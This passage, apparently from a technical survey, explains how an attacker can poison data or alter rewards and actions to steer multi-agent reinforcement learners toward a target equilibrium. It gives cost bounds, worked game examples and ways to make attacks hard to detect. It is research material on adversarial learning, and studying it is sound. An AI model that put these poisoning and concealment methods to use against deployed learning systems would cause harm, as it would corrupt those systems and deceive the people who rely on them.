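The cost is $10 \times (2.1 + 2.1 + 1.1) = 53$. The column player would still rather defect against a defector, but the row player cooperates whatever the column player does. The column player's best reply to cooperation is now cooperation, so (C,C) is the only Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed. If the learners allow for errors of 0.5 in each estimate, the costs of the two attacks are 83 and 104.

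Skipping the 1.1 as well would lower the cost to 42, but mutual defection would remain an equilibrium, and learners that compute an equilibrium from the data could return that one instead.

This attack saves 11 by assuming more about the column player. Under the dominance attack, the column player needs to look only at its own rewards. Here it must also predict that the row player will cooperate, so it has to know the row player's rewards and trust the row player to act on them. In the main setting of the dominance attack, agents don't see one another's rewards. If the column player thinks the chance that the row player will defect is more than 1 in 11, it does better to defect too. Monderer and Tennenholtz prefer dominance for this kind of reason. They argue that avoiding dominated actions is rational on any reasonable definition, whereas the case for expecting equilibrium play is disputed,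 particularly when a game has several equilibria.

This example is only an illustration, because the prisoner's dilemma is a general-sum game and the theorems on poisoning data to install a Nash equilibrium cover only two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The restriction has a mathematical reason. In a linear program, any point halfway between two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, but that isn't true here. The attacker could instead have raised the column player's reward for cooperating with a defector and left the row player's at 0, again for 53. Halfway between these two attacks, both rewards are 0.55, each player prefers to defect against a defector, and mutual defection is an equilibrium again. So no single linear program can describe all the games in which (C,C) is the only equilibrium. With two actions each, the attacker can solve one program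 for each way of removing the rival equilibrium and keep the result that changes the rewards less, but larger games have many more ways. For general-sum games, *The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes back to installing dominance, because uniqueness is hard to determine there.

### The unique Nash set

In a zero-sum game, a single number $R(a_1,a_2)$ describes both payoffs: the row player receives it and the column player loses it. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* defines the unique Nash set of a joint policy as the set of all games in which that policy is the only Nash equilibrium. For a deterministic target $(\pi_1^\dagger,\pi_2^\dagger)$ in a one-shot game, the set consists of the games with

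$$R(a_1,\pi_2^\dagger) \;<\; R(\pi_1^\dagger,\pi_2^\dagger) \;<\; R(\pi_1^\dagger,a_2) \quad \text{for all } a_1 \ne \pi_1^\dagger,\ a_2 \ne \pi_2^\dagger.$$

The row player earns less if it alone leaves the target, and the column player loses more if it alone leaves. (The published formula has the two outer terms the wrong way round, but the example of a successful attack in the same paper follows the order given here.)

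These inequalities guarantee only that the target is a strict equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviates alone does worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, other equilibria could exist alongside a strict one, but in a zero-sum game they can't, because equilibria there are interchangeable. If $(\pi_1^\dagger,\pi_2^\dagger)$ and $(p,q)$ are both equilibria, then so is $(\pi_1^\dagger,q)$, and all three give the row player the same payoff. But if $q$ put any probability on an action other than $\pi_2^\dagger$, then by the right-hand inequality the row player would get more than that payoff by playing $\pi_1^\dagger$ against $q$, contradicting this. The same argument rules out any other $p$.

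The unique Nash set is therefore a polytope, a region with flat sides, so the attacker can optimize over it with a linear program. As before, the attacker requires each strict inequality to hold by a margin of at least $\iota$. In a Markov game, the Q values must satisfy the same inequalities in every state and period.

A Nash equilibrium requires far fewer conditions than dominance. With two players and ten actions each, the attacker must satisfy 18 inequalities in each state and period, compared with 180 for dominance. None of the 18 involves a joint action in which both players leave the target, so the attacker needs records only for the target's row and column, which contain 19 of the 100 joint actions.

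The attack also requires less of the learners in a zero-sum game than in the example with a cost of 53. Each player can work out the other's rewards by changing the sign of its own. The target action guarantees its player at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does, and no other choice does, so a player who maximizes its worst-case payoff will pick it without having to predict the opponent. Han and colleagues note that a strict equilibrium of a zero-sum game is also its only coarse correlated equilibrium, so the attack works on learners who look for a coarse correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

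### Moving every plausible game inside

*Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* uses "theory of mind" to mean the set of games the attacker believes the learners might infer from the data. The set contains one game if the learners take plain averages, and two if they add and subtract a bonus of $c/\sqrt{N}$ for an action with $N$ records. If they use confidence intervals for rewards and transitions, the possible Q functions form a polytope with exponentially many corners.

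The attack succeeds exactly when the whole set of plausible games lies inside the unique Nash set. Checking every corner of a complicated polytope would take too long, so the attacker encloses it in a box, using lower and upper bounds on the Q values as in the dominance attack, and requires

$$\overline{Q}_h\big(s,(a_1,\pi^\dagger_{2,h}(s))\big) + \iota \;\le\; \underline{Q}_h\big(s,\pi^\dagger_h(s)\big), \qquad \overline{Q}_h\big(s,\pi^\dagger_h(s)\big) + \iota \;\le\; \underline{Q}_h\big(s,(\pi^\dagger_{1,h}(s),a_2)\big).$$

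Normally, finding the value of a future state requires solving a game, and that value isn't a linear function of the rewards. But if the inequalities hold in the next period, the target is the equilibrium there, so the value is the target's Q value. The attacker can then minimise the sum of absolute reward changes with a linear program, using the same duality step as the dominance attack.

A feasible attack exists if the data include every joint action in which at least one player follows the target, in every state and period, and the reward intervals satisfy

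$$\rho^R_h(s,\mathbf{a}) \;\le\; \frac{b-\iota}{4H}.$$

The proof uses an extreme attack that sets the target's reward to 0, the rest of its row to $b$ and the rest of its column to $-b$. In a one-shot game where all intervals have half-width $\rho$, this attack works whenever $b - \rho \ge \rho + \iota$. Intervals twice as wide as the theorem allows would still work, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

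Even so, these intervals have to be narrower than dominance allows in a general-sum game. With $b = 10$ and $\iota = 0.1$, the extreme attack works with a half-width of up to 4.95, while the dominance attack works with up to 9.95. In the extreme attack, the target's reward has to sit between the other two groups of rewards, so two gaps must fit between $-b$ and $b$. In a general-sum game, the attacker can use the full range for each player separately. The attacker needs far fewer joint actions in the data, but halving the width of the intervals usually takes about four times as many records for each one.

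### What the experiments measured

*Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* reports two experiments, both on one-shot games. One uses rock-paper-scissors, with a single record of each of the five joint actions in which at least one player plays rock. The target is for both to play rock. With $\iota = 0.01$ and no allowance for uncertainty, the linear program changes two rewards by 1.01 each, a total of 2.02, so that rock beats paper by 0.01 instead of losing by 1. The extreme attack requires a total change of 4. The dominance attack is impossible on these data because four joint actions are missing. If the data included one record of each, making rock dominant would require a total change of 4.02, so installing only a Nash equilibrium takes about half as much change in this game.

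The other experiment uses matching pennies, where the row player wants the two coins to match. Rewards are random, between 0 and 1 for a match and between $-1$ and 0 otherwise, and the target is two heads. The table gives the average costs:

| Records of each joint action | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash attack** | 1.06 | 9.09 | 99.47 |
| **Dominance attack** | 2.06 | 18.31 | 198.38 |
| **Extreme attack** | 2.12 | 16.08 | 250.46 |

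The dominance attack again appears to require twice as much change to the rewards, but here that is probably because the two attacks count changes differently. The row player's average reward is 0.5 for a match and $-0.5$ for a mismatch. If the attacker raises the row player's average reward for heads against tails from $-0.5$ to 0.51, heads becomes dominant for both players, and both playing heads becomes the only equilibrium. The Nash attack counts a change to the shared reward once, while the dominance attack adds up the changes to both players' rewards, which would account for the factor of two. Rock-paper-scissors is better evidence that installing a Nash equilibrium requires less change to the rewards.

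A reward of 0.01 would also look odd in rock-paper-scissors, where every real reward is $-1$, 0 or 1. Han and colleagues study changes to a game's payoff table that use only values from a fixed set, partly because unusual values make an attack easy to detect. In a zero-sum game the set must have at least three values, since the target's payoff has to lie strictly between two others, so this attack can't work on a game with only wins and losses. To find the smallest change, they try each allowed value for the target and move every other payoff to the nearest allowed value that satisfies the inequalities. For rock-paper-scissors, the payoffs change by a total of 4 instead of 2.02. The restriction matters less when the learners average many records. With ten records of each joint action, an attacker can edit some of the losses and leave the rest, so that every recorded reward is still $-1$,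 0 or 1. The total change is then 22, compared with 20.2 without the restriction.

### Changing the game itself

The target policies so far have been deterministic. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) also allows random target policies. A designer changes the rewards of a two-player zero-sum Markov game directly, and the players know the new rewards exactly. The designer may also want the game's value, which is the row player's expected total reward at equilibrium, to fall in a chosen range. The designer can be an attacker who wants to favour one side or someone trying to make an unfair game fair.

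In a one-shot game, let $p$ and $q$ be the two players' target probabilities, and let $I$ and $J$ be the sets of actions to which they give positive probability. The target is the only equilibrium, with value $v$, if and only if two conditions hold. The first concerns what each player gains by switching:

$$\sum_j R(i,j)\,q_j \;\begin{cases} = v & i \in I\\ < v & i \notin I\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \sum_i p_i R(i,j) \;\begin{cases} = v & j \in J\\ > v & j \notin J.\end{cases}$$

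A player is indifferent among the actions it is meant to use and does strictly worse with any other. The second condition is that this matrix is invertible:

$$\begin{bmatrix} R_{IJ} & -\mathbf{1} \\ \mathbf{1}^\top & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $R_{IJ}$ is the part of the payoff table with rows in $I$ and columns in $J$. The matrix describes the equations for the column player's probabilities and the value, and if it is invertible, they have only one solution. For example, if every payoff is zero, any way of randomising over all the actions satisfies the first condition, but the matrix is not invertible and the game has infinitely many equilibria.

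An invertible matrix is square, so $I$ and $J$ must have the same size. A designer therefore cannot install a unique equilibrium in which one player randomises between two actions while the other always plays the same one, because some other mix would also be an equilibrium. Wu and colleagues prove that a target policy can be made the unique equilibrium of a Markov game exactly when the two players use the same number of actions as each other in every state and period, and the desired range of values includes a number strictly between $-Hb$ and $Hb$. Every deterministic policy meets the first requirement, since each player uses one action.

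To prove that these conditions suffice, Wu and colleagues build a generalised rock-paper-scissors game for any such target. Every action that a player is meant to use has one win and one loss, scaled so that they cancel out on average. Any other action loses 1 to each action the opponent is meant to use. The target is the game's only equilibrium, and the game's value is 0.

The Relax And Perturb algorithm uses the same game to make the matrix invertible. The switching condition is linear, apart from its strict inequalities, which a small margin handles, but the invertibility condition is nonlinear and would make the optimisation hard. The algorithm therefore solves the program without the invertibility condition, then adds a small random multiple of the generalised rock-paper-scissors game to the solution. This leaves the target and the value unchanged and makes the matrix invertible for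 all but finitely many multiples, so the result is correct with probability 1. As the margins shrink, the cost approaches the minimum.

In one experiment, the designer starts from a simple version of two-finger Morra, a guessing game with payoffs of 2 and $-3$ in the first row and $-3$ and 4 in the second. Both players show one finger with probability 7/12, and the row player loses an average of 1/12 per round. Changing the payoffs to 2.04, $-2.86$, $-2.86$ and 4 makes the game fair without changing how either player should play. In another experiment, the designer makes all five actions of an extended rock-paper-scissors game equally likely at a cost of 4. Wu and colleagues also ran the algorithm on random games. On a laptop, it handled a game with 512 actions per player in about ten seconds.

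An attacker still cannot use poisoned records to install a policy that randomizes if the learners allow for uncertainty about the payoffs, because the equilibrium probabilities depend on the exact payoffs. If the first payoff in the original Morra game were 2.1 instead of 2, the equilibrium probability of showing one finger would fall from 0.583 to 0.579. When learners consider both payoffs plausible, the attacker cannot make the same policy the unique Nash equilibrium of every game they consider.

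### Promises and edits

The cost of changing a game also depends on when the designer pays. Wu and colleagues describe two companies that bottle water from the same spring. SpringRow can filter out moderate pollution, and SpringCol can't. If both pollute the water or both keep it clean, neither gains an advantage, but if only one pollutes, SpringRow gains an advantage of 1. At the original equilibrium, each company pollutes half the time. A government that wants both to stop needs to change only the payoff for SpringRow polluting alone, from 1 to $-0.01$. The total change to the payoff table, 1.01, is the one-time cost. The "forever cost" counts only changes to the payoffs of joint actions that the players keep choosing. Here it is zero, because SpringRow doesn't pollute at the new equilibrium and so is never fined.

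K-implementation, the scheme of promised payments that Monderer and Tennenholtz studied, works on the same principle. Here $k$ is the most the outsider may have to pay in total once the players avoid dominated actions. The outsider cannot fine anyone, forbid an action or rewrite the rules. It must be able to see what the players do, and they must believe that it will pay.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that inducing a deterministic joint action costs nothing exactly when that joint action is already a Nash equilibrium. As in the example of the two servers, the outsider promises a player payment only if another player departs from the target, so it pays nothing when everyone plays the target. Inducing a random equilibrium also costs nothing. The outsider draws an action for each player with the equilibrium probabilities, recommends it privately, and promises to pay players who follow their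 recommendation only if another player does not.

Even when the target is already an equilibrium, a data poisoner has to change rewards to rule out any others. Here the target, with agent 1 on the fast server and agent 2 on the slow one, is an equilibrium, but so is the reverse. If the poisoner can assume the agents will play an equilibrium, it only has to make the fast server dominant for agent 1, by raising agent 1's reward for sharing it from 3 to 4.1. Agent 2 then does best on the slow server. With ten records of each joint action, this changes the recorded rewards by a total of 11, compared with 52 for the dominance attack.

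If the target is not an equilibrium, the outsider has to keep paying the players to stay there, because it can't punish them for deviating. In the prisoner's dilemma, it pays 4 for each round of mutual cooperation. A designer who can also lower payoffs could reduce the payoff for defecting instead, and pay nothing in rounds when both players cooperate.

Promises also differ from edits in that the outsider must make them publicly and credibly, whereas poisoned data work only if the learners believe they are real. Players may collude to collect the promised payments, a problem Monderer and Tennenholtz leave for later work. If both agents choose the fast server, they receive 16 in total, including the promised 10, compared with 10 under the intended arrangement.

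Wu points out another difference, which matters when an attacker changes payoffs round by round. K-implementation assumes that the players already know the game. Players who have to learn it will try the unwanted joint actions, especially in the early rounds, so the attacker incurs a cost for payoff changes that would cost nothing if the players knew the game.

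## How can an attacker steer agents while they learn?

An attacker who intercepts rewards during play changes only the rewards that agents actually earn, while one who edits stored data has to change every record that might give an agent a reason to leave the target. If the attacker intercepting rewards makes every departure from the target unattractive and leaves the target's rewards unchanged, it makes fewer changes as the agents learn, and almost none once they have settled on the target.

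### Changing the payoffs of a repeated game

*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, by Ma, Wu and Zhu, applies this idea to a one-shot game that $n$ agents repeat for $T$ rounds. Before each round, a designer sets the payoffs for every joint action. The agents then choose, and each sees only its own payoff. The designer knows the original game and how fast the agents' regret grows, but not which algorithms they use. Each round's cost is the size of the change to the payoffs of the joint action the agents chose. If the cost counted every altered cell of the payoff table, the total cost of a fixed redesign would be proportional to $T$.

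The simplest design requires that the target $\mathbf{a}^\dagger$ pay each agent an amount at least $\rho$ away from both the lowest and the highest possible payoff. If $d(\mathbf{a})$ is the number of agents who play their target action, the new payoffs are

$$r_i(\mathbf{a}) = \begin{cases} r_i^0(\mathbf{a}^\dagger) + \big(1 - \tfrac{d(\mathbf{a})}{n}\big)\rho & \text{if } a_i = a_i^\dagger,\\[4pt] r_i^0(\mathbf{a}^\dagger) - \tfrac{d(\mathbf{a})}{n}\,\rho & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

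where $r_i^0$ is the original payoff. The target's own payoffs don't change, because there $d(\mathbf{a}) = n$. An agent that switches to its target action gains exactly $(1 - 1/n)\rho$, whatever the others do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 and payoffs run from 0 to 5, so $\rho$ can be as large as 2. The designer can also skip any change that would work against it, such as raising the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 3. The agents then face this game:

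| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| **Row plays D** | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now the dominant strategy. The designer changes rewards only in rounds when exactly one player cooperates, by 4 for the cooperator and 3 for the defector.

Each departure from the target adds at least $(1-1/n)\rho$ to the agent's regret, so the expected number of off-target rounds is at most

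$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)]}{(1-1/n)\,\rho}.$$

For agents using EXP3.P, the number of off-target rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$. The designer incurs a cost only in those rounds, and the cost per round is bounded, so the total cost also grows like $\sqrt{T}$. The bound is proportional to the agents' regret, so the designer can steer better learners at a lower total cost.

This design fails if the target action already gives an agent the lowest possible payoff, because no other action can give less. For example, the designer may want the row player in rock-paper-scissors to play rock and the column player to play paper, so that the row player always loses. Ma, Wu and Zhu handle such targets by changing the payoffs over time. They use the simple design to build a game in which the target has intermediate payoffs, then mix it with a second game in which every joint action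 gives the target's original payoffs. If regret grows like $T^\alpha$, the first game's weight in round $t$ is $t^{\alpha+\epsilon-1}$, for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and $1-\alpha$.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the row player in round 1,000 loses 0.75 by playing rock against paper and 0.87 by playing anything else. By round ten million, the losses are 0.96 and 0.98. Rock always loses slightly less than the alternatives, but this advantage shrinks as the change to the target's payoff approaches zero. Agents can ignore an advantage that shrinks too fast without building up much regret, while one that shrinks too slowly requires larger changes to the target's payoff. For agents whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the best balance in the proof makes both the number of off-target rounds and the total change to the payoffs they receive grow like $T^{3/4}$.

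The simulations used EXP3.P agents in four games, and the results are averages over five runs. The targets were for all three players to volunteer, for both farmers to graze ten sheep, for both prisoners to keep silent, and for the row player to lose at rock-paper-scissors. The table gives the share of rounds in which the agents played the target, with the average cost per round in brackets.

| Rounds | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
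|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 85% (0.71) | 94% (0.28) | 98% (0.09) | 99% (0.03) |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | 60% (0.98) | 82% (0.44) | 94% (0.15) | 98% (0.05) |
| **Shared pasture** | 41% (9.4) | 77% (4.2) | 92% (1.4) | 98% (0.5) |
| **Rock-paper-scissors** | 34% (1.7) | 60% (1.2) | 76% (0.73) | 88% (0.40) |

The results fit the theory, but a sublinear cost can still be large. In rock-paper-scissors, the total cost over ten million rounds was about 4 million, and the agents were still off target in one round out of eight.

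The designer can avoid unusual payoffs such as $-0.96$ by replacing each one with a random win or loss that has the same average. In the simulations, this changed the share of rounds in which agents played the target by at most one percentage point. Both players may then lose the same round, but agents who see only their own payoffs cannot notice. Han and colleagues prove that a fixed payoff table with only two values can also make a target dominant in a general-sum game. The target must then give every agent the higher value, so an online attacker would have to keep changing the target's rewards unless they were already that high.

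### Where one kind of manipulation fails

Liu and Lai extended online attacks to Markov games. The agents play $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, for a total of $T = KH$ steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attacker can change the rewards the agents receive and override the actions they choose.

Loss counts off-target actions, and cost gives overriding one action the same weight as the largest possible change to a reward. This equal weighting is a convention. In a real system, access to one could be much harder to get than access to the other.

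In their first two theorems, Liu and Lai prove that for some games and targets, no attack that only overrides actions can keep both loss and cost sublinear, even if the attacker knows the whole game. The same holds for attacks that only change rewards, provided the altered average rewards stay between 0 and 1. Without this limit, the attacker could give any departure from the target a reward of $-H$, but this would be easy to detect.

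The proofs start from the fact that, under a successful attack, the agents follow the target in almost every step. Any fixed change to the rewards or actions of target play would therefore recur in almost every step, and the total manipulation would grow in proportion to $T$. To make it grow more slowly than $T$, the attacker must leave target play unchanged and make departures from it worse. This is impossible if target play already gives an agent the minimum possible reward.

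In the example for action overrides, two agents play a one-shot game and always receive the same reward: 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.1 if both defect. The attacker wants them to learn mutual defection. Overriding actions only replaces one joint action with another, so the agents still receive at least 0.1 when they depart from mutual defection. To make defection better than some alternative by a margin $\epsilon$, the attacker has to raise the average reward for mutual defection above $0.1 + \epsilon$. It can do this only by regularly replacing mutual defection with another joint action, so the attack cost is proportional to $T$.

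The theorem covers only attacks that follow a fixed rule based on the current step, state and actions, so it leaves out fading attacks like the one Ma, Wu and Zhu used for rock-paper-scissors. A fading attack would work in this game. The attacker could replace mutual defection with mutual cooperation less and less often, and keep the reward for a lone defector halfway between the reward for mutual defection and 0.1. Each agent would then always do slightly better by defecting. Against learners such as EXP3.P, whose guarantee holds when payoffs change over time, the total amount of tampering would grow sublinearly.

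The example for reward changes has two steps and three states, and the agents again receive equal rewards. The target is for both to defect everywhere. If they defect in the first state, they each receive 0.2 and usually move to a bad state, where mutual defection pays 0.1. If either cooperates, they usually move to a good state, where mutual defection pays 0.9. "Usually" means with probability 0.9, and otherwise they move to the other state. Following the target is worth

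$$0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.38.$$

An agent that cooperates in the first step has an expected reward of $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$ from the second step. Even if the attacker cuts its first reward to zero, cooperating is still better by 0.44.

The attacker has to close this gap by changing rewards that the agents also receive when they follow the target. The smallest change that works is to cut the reward for mutual defection in the good state by 0.55. Agents who follow the target reach that state in a tenth of all episodes, so the two agents' rewards change by a total of about 0.11 per episode on average for as long as the attack lasts. Fading doesn't help here, because the gap of 0.44 never shrinks. An attacker that remembered the first step could cut the good state's rewards only after an agent departs from the target. The theorem doesn't cover this, but the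 rewards would then no longer fit a Markov game, which the agents' algorithms assume.

### Overriding actions

When only one kind of manipulation is available, Liu and Lai give conditions under which it is enough. Their action attack, the $d$-portion attack, requires that in every state and step some joint action be worse than the target for every agent at once, assuming that everyone follows the target afterwards. Call the worst-case difference $\Delta_{\min}$. If all $m$ agents choose their target actions, the attacker does nothing. Otherwise, it replaces the joint action with either the target or the worse joint action. If $k$ agents chose their target actions, the probability of the target is

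$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2m}.$$

Each agent that switches to its target action raises this probability by $1/(2m)$, so it gains at least $\Delta_{\min}/(2m)$.

Dividing the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma by 5 keeps rewards between 0 and 1. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. The attacker's target is mutual cooperation, which gives both players 0.4 more than mutual defection. If one player defects, the attacker replaces the joint action with mutual cooperation with probability 3/4 and with mutual defection otherwise, so both players receive 0.5 on average. If both defect, the attacker chooses between the same two outcomes with equal probability, and they receive 0.4 on average. Each player therefore gets 0.1 more on average by cooperating, whatever the other does.

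If each agent's regret is at most $\mathcal{R}(T)$, the expected loss is at most $2m^2\mathcal{R}(T)/\Delta_{\min}$ and the expected cost is at most $2m^3\mathcal{R}(T)/\Delta_{\min}$. For games with several steps, the proof also requires the smallest difference at each step to be at least the sum of the largest differences at all later steps. If the difference is the same at every step, this condition fails for episodes of three or more steps.

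### Changing rewards

The reward attack, the $\eta$-gap attack, also leaves the rewards alone when every agent follows the target. If any agent departs, every agent that followed the target still receives its normal target reward $R_{i,h}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))$. Each agent that departed receives

$$R_{i,h}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) - \eta - (H-h)\,\Delta_R,$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest average rewards in the game. A departure might lead to better states, but the later rewards there can be higher by at most $\Delta_R$ in each of the $H-h$ remaining steps. The penalty cancels this possible advantage and leaves the target action ahead by at least $\eta$.

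In the scaled prisoner's dilemma with $\eta = 0.1$, there are no later steps, and the agents see this game:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5 |
| **Row plays D** | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Each defection adds 0.1 to the defector's regret. Suppose each player's regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, the square root of the number of rounds. Neither player can then defect more than 10,000 times. Liu and Lai's general bounds give the same figure for the loss and a limit on the cost:

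$$\text{Loss} \le \frac{m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{\eta} = \frac{2 \times 1{,}000}{0.1} = 20{,}000, \qquad \text{Cost} \le \frac{m^2\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{\eta} = \frac{4 \times 1{,}000}{0.1} = 40{,}000.$$

At most 1% of the two million actions, or 20,000, are defections. The cost bound allows for changing each player's reward by 1 after every defection, but in this game the attacker changes the rewards by a total of 1.1 when one player defects and 0.6 when both do. The cost therefore cannot exceed 22,000. Adding 3 to each player's original payoff for mutual cooperation, as in the first example attack on this game, would change the scaled rewards by 1.2 million over a million rounds of cooperation.

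A larger $\eta$ makes the agents learn faster. The attacker could raise it to 0.6 here, so that defectors receive nothing, and the bound on off-target actions would fall to 3,333. Longer games leave less room, because the penalty cannot exceed the target's reward:

$$R_{i,h}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \;\ge\; \eta + (H-h)\,\Delta_R.$$

If the players play the scaled prisoner's dilemma twice per episode, the condition fails at the first step, where it requires $0.6 \ge 0.1 + 1$. A much smaller penalty would be enough, because their first action doesn't affect the second game. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and Liu and Lai acknowledge that it may not always hold in practice. For a single learner in a linear MDP, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) characterises exactly when reward poisoning can work.

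### Using both

An attacker who can change both actions and rewards needs neither condition and doesn't need to know the game. In Liu and Lai's mixed attack, the attacker does nothing to an agent that chooses its target action. If an agent chooses any other action, the attacker replaces it with the target action and sets the agent's reward to 0.

The environment then always receives the target joint action, so an agent's choice no longer affects which state comes next. Agents therefore can't reach more attractive later states by deviating from the target, which is what defeats attacks that change only rewards. Each agent compares only its normal reward for the target with the 0 it gets for any other action, so the target is best whenever that reward is positive. The attack gives no incentive to an agent whose normal reward for the target is 0.

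Let $R_{\min}$ be the smallest average reward that the target gives any agent in any state and step. Then

$$\text{Loss} \le \frac{m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}, \qquad \text{Cost} \le \frac{2m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}.$$

In the scaled prisoner's dilemma, $R_{\min} = 0.6$. With the same regret as before, there are therefore at most 3,333 off-target actions, and the cost is at most 6,667.

These figures suggest that the mixed attack needs little manipulation, but it assumes very strong access. An attacker that can override any agent's action controls what happens in the environment from the first step, and the agents' learning only reduces how often it has to intervene. The attack also needs this access to every agent, while an attacker that can reach only one agent can influence the others only through that agent.

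Liu and Lai tested the three attacks on the two-step game above, over ten million episodes. The victims used V-learning, an algorithm in which each agent learns separately. When the target was mutual defection in every state, the loss and cost of the mixed attack grew sublinearly, while those of the other two attacks grew in proportion to $T$. They then changed the target to cooperation in the first and bad states and defection in the good state, and all three attacks succeeded at sublinear cost.

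### An attacker without a target policy

The mixed attack requires a target policy. In Liu and Lai's black-box setting, the attacker has only its own reward function and must learn which joint policy earns it the most reward. Its loss is the difference between the reward it would get under that policy and the reward it gets.

The attacker spends the first $\tau$ episodes exploring. In each episode, it overrides all the agents' actions with a policy that might be best for the attacker, according to optimistic estimates from the data so far. It also gives every agent a reward of 1 regardless of the agent's action, which keeps the agents from learning to prefer any action. The attacker computes upper and lower bounds on the value of each policy it tries, and keeps the policy with the smallest gap between them. It then uses the mixed attack to steer the agents toward that policy.

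Exploring for longer gives a better target but leaves less time to use it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected loss is at most of the order of

$$\tau + \sqrt{K} + \frac{K}{\sqrt{\tau}}.$$

The first term is the loss during exploration, the second comes from the agents' learning, and the third comes from the error in the chosen target, repeated over $K$ episodes. With $\tau = K^{2/3}$, the first and third terms both equal $K^{2/3}$, and the total cost grows at the same rate. For a million episodes, the attacker explores for 10,000.

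Liu and Lai tested this attack on three simulated robots that collect cans and have to manage their batteries. In one version, the attacker tried to maximise the first robot's rewards. In the second, it tried to minimise the rewards of the other two robots. Over ten million episodes, the attacker did nearly as well as one that knew the target from the start.

The theory does not explain this result. The game has eight states, eight joint actions and six steps, and the attacker's reward per episode cannot exceed 6. With $\tau = K^{2/3}$, the published bound on the error in the target is about 50 per episode at 95% confidence. The bound is uninformative until it falls below 6, which takes more than seven billion episodes. It also grows with the number of joint actions.

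### Steering with payments

Researchers have separately studied how an outsider, or mediator, can influence learning agents by paying them. The mediator can add to rewards but can't reduce them. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) considers a mediator that wants the agents to reach a particular equilibrium of the existing game. Without the mediator, the agents may settle on a worse one.

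Any fixed total budget is too small if the game lasts long enough. Consider two players who can coordinate on a good equilibrium or a bad one. Suppose they stay at the bad equilibrium whenever the mediator's offers leave it an equilibrium, and otherwise choose a joint action for which the mediator pays them more than 0.5 in total. A budget of $B$ covers fewer than $2B$ of these payments. The players spend almost all other rounds at the bad equilibrium, and their regret stays low enough for them to count as no-regret learners.

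A budget that grows sublinearly is enough. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a deterministic target $\mathbf{d}$ in a one-shot game, the mediator pays

$$p_i(\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{1}[a_i = d_i]\,\big(\alpha + \mathbb{1}[\text{some other player departs from } \mathbf{d}]\big).$$

The payment of 1 compensates a player for sticking to the target when others do not, as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's schemes. The small bonus $\alpha$ makes the target strictly dominant, which gives learning agents a reason to move towards it.

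Unlike the attacker in the reward attack, the mediator has to pay this bonus even when everyone follows the target, so its payments over $T$ rounds include an amount proportional to $\alpha T$. A smaller bonus reduces this amount but lets the agents depart from the target more often, in proportion to $\mathcal{R}(T)/\alpha$. Choosing $\alpha$ to balance the two gives a total payment that grows like $T^{3/4}$ if regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$. The fading design for rock-paper-scissors has the same rate because it also has to change the rewards for target play.

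For two players, a million rounds and regret of 1,000 (rescaled to allow for the payments), Zhang and colleagues' theorem limits payments to an average of 0.18 per player per round, or about 180,000 per player in total, and limits off-target rounds to 9%. In the scaled prisoner's dilemma, where the attacker can also reduce rewards, the bound on its total cost was 40,000.

As with Monderer and Tennenholtz's promises, the payments can shrink to zero only if the target is an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma isn't one, so a mediator cannot steer agents to it at sublinear cost. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) makes the same point for mean-field games, which model very large groups of similar agents.

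Agents are harder to steer in games with several moves and hidden information. If the mediator sees only how each round unfolded, and not what players would have done in situations that didn't arise, Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on individual payments works for every game. In their example, $n$ players hunt together, and everyone gains if all hunt a stag, but each can settle for a hare. The mediator needs to encourage stag hunting without still paying for it once everyone is doing it. It has the chance to do so only about $1/n$ as often as players benefit from hunting hares, so each payment has to exceed $n/2$. Steering becomes possible if the cap can grow like $T^{1/8}$, and the average payment then falls like $T^{-1/8}$.

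### Learning what the agents want

The mediator in these results knows the agents' rewards. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed how an outsider can work out these rewards from the agents' behaviour. With no-regret learners, the outsider can't do this by varying the payment for an action and seeing when the agent starts to choose it, because the agent's current choices also reflect past payments.

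The outsider instead runs its own learning algorithm, which chooses payments to minimise the agent's total reward while the agent tries to maximise it. If one action is worth 0.4 more to the agent than another, the outsider's average payments approach an extra 0.4 for the worse action, which makes the two equal, so the outsider can infer the difference in rewards from its payments. With several agents, the outsider uses private signals to study each one separately. Learning all the differences to within $\varepsilon$ takes a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and polynomial in the number of joint actions. The outsider can then steer the agents to the outcome that is best for itself after subtracting its payments, even if that outcome requires paying them for ever.

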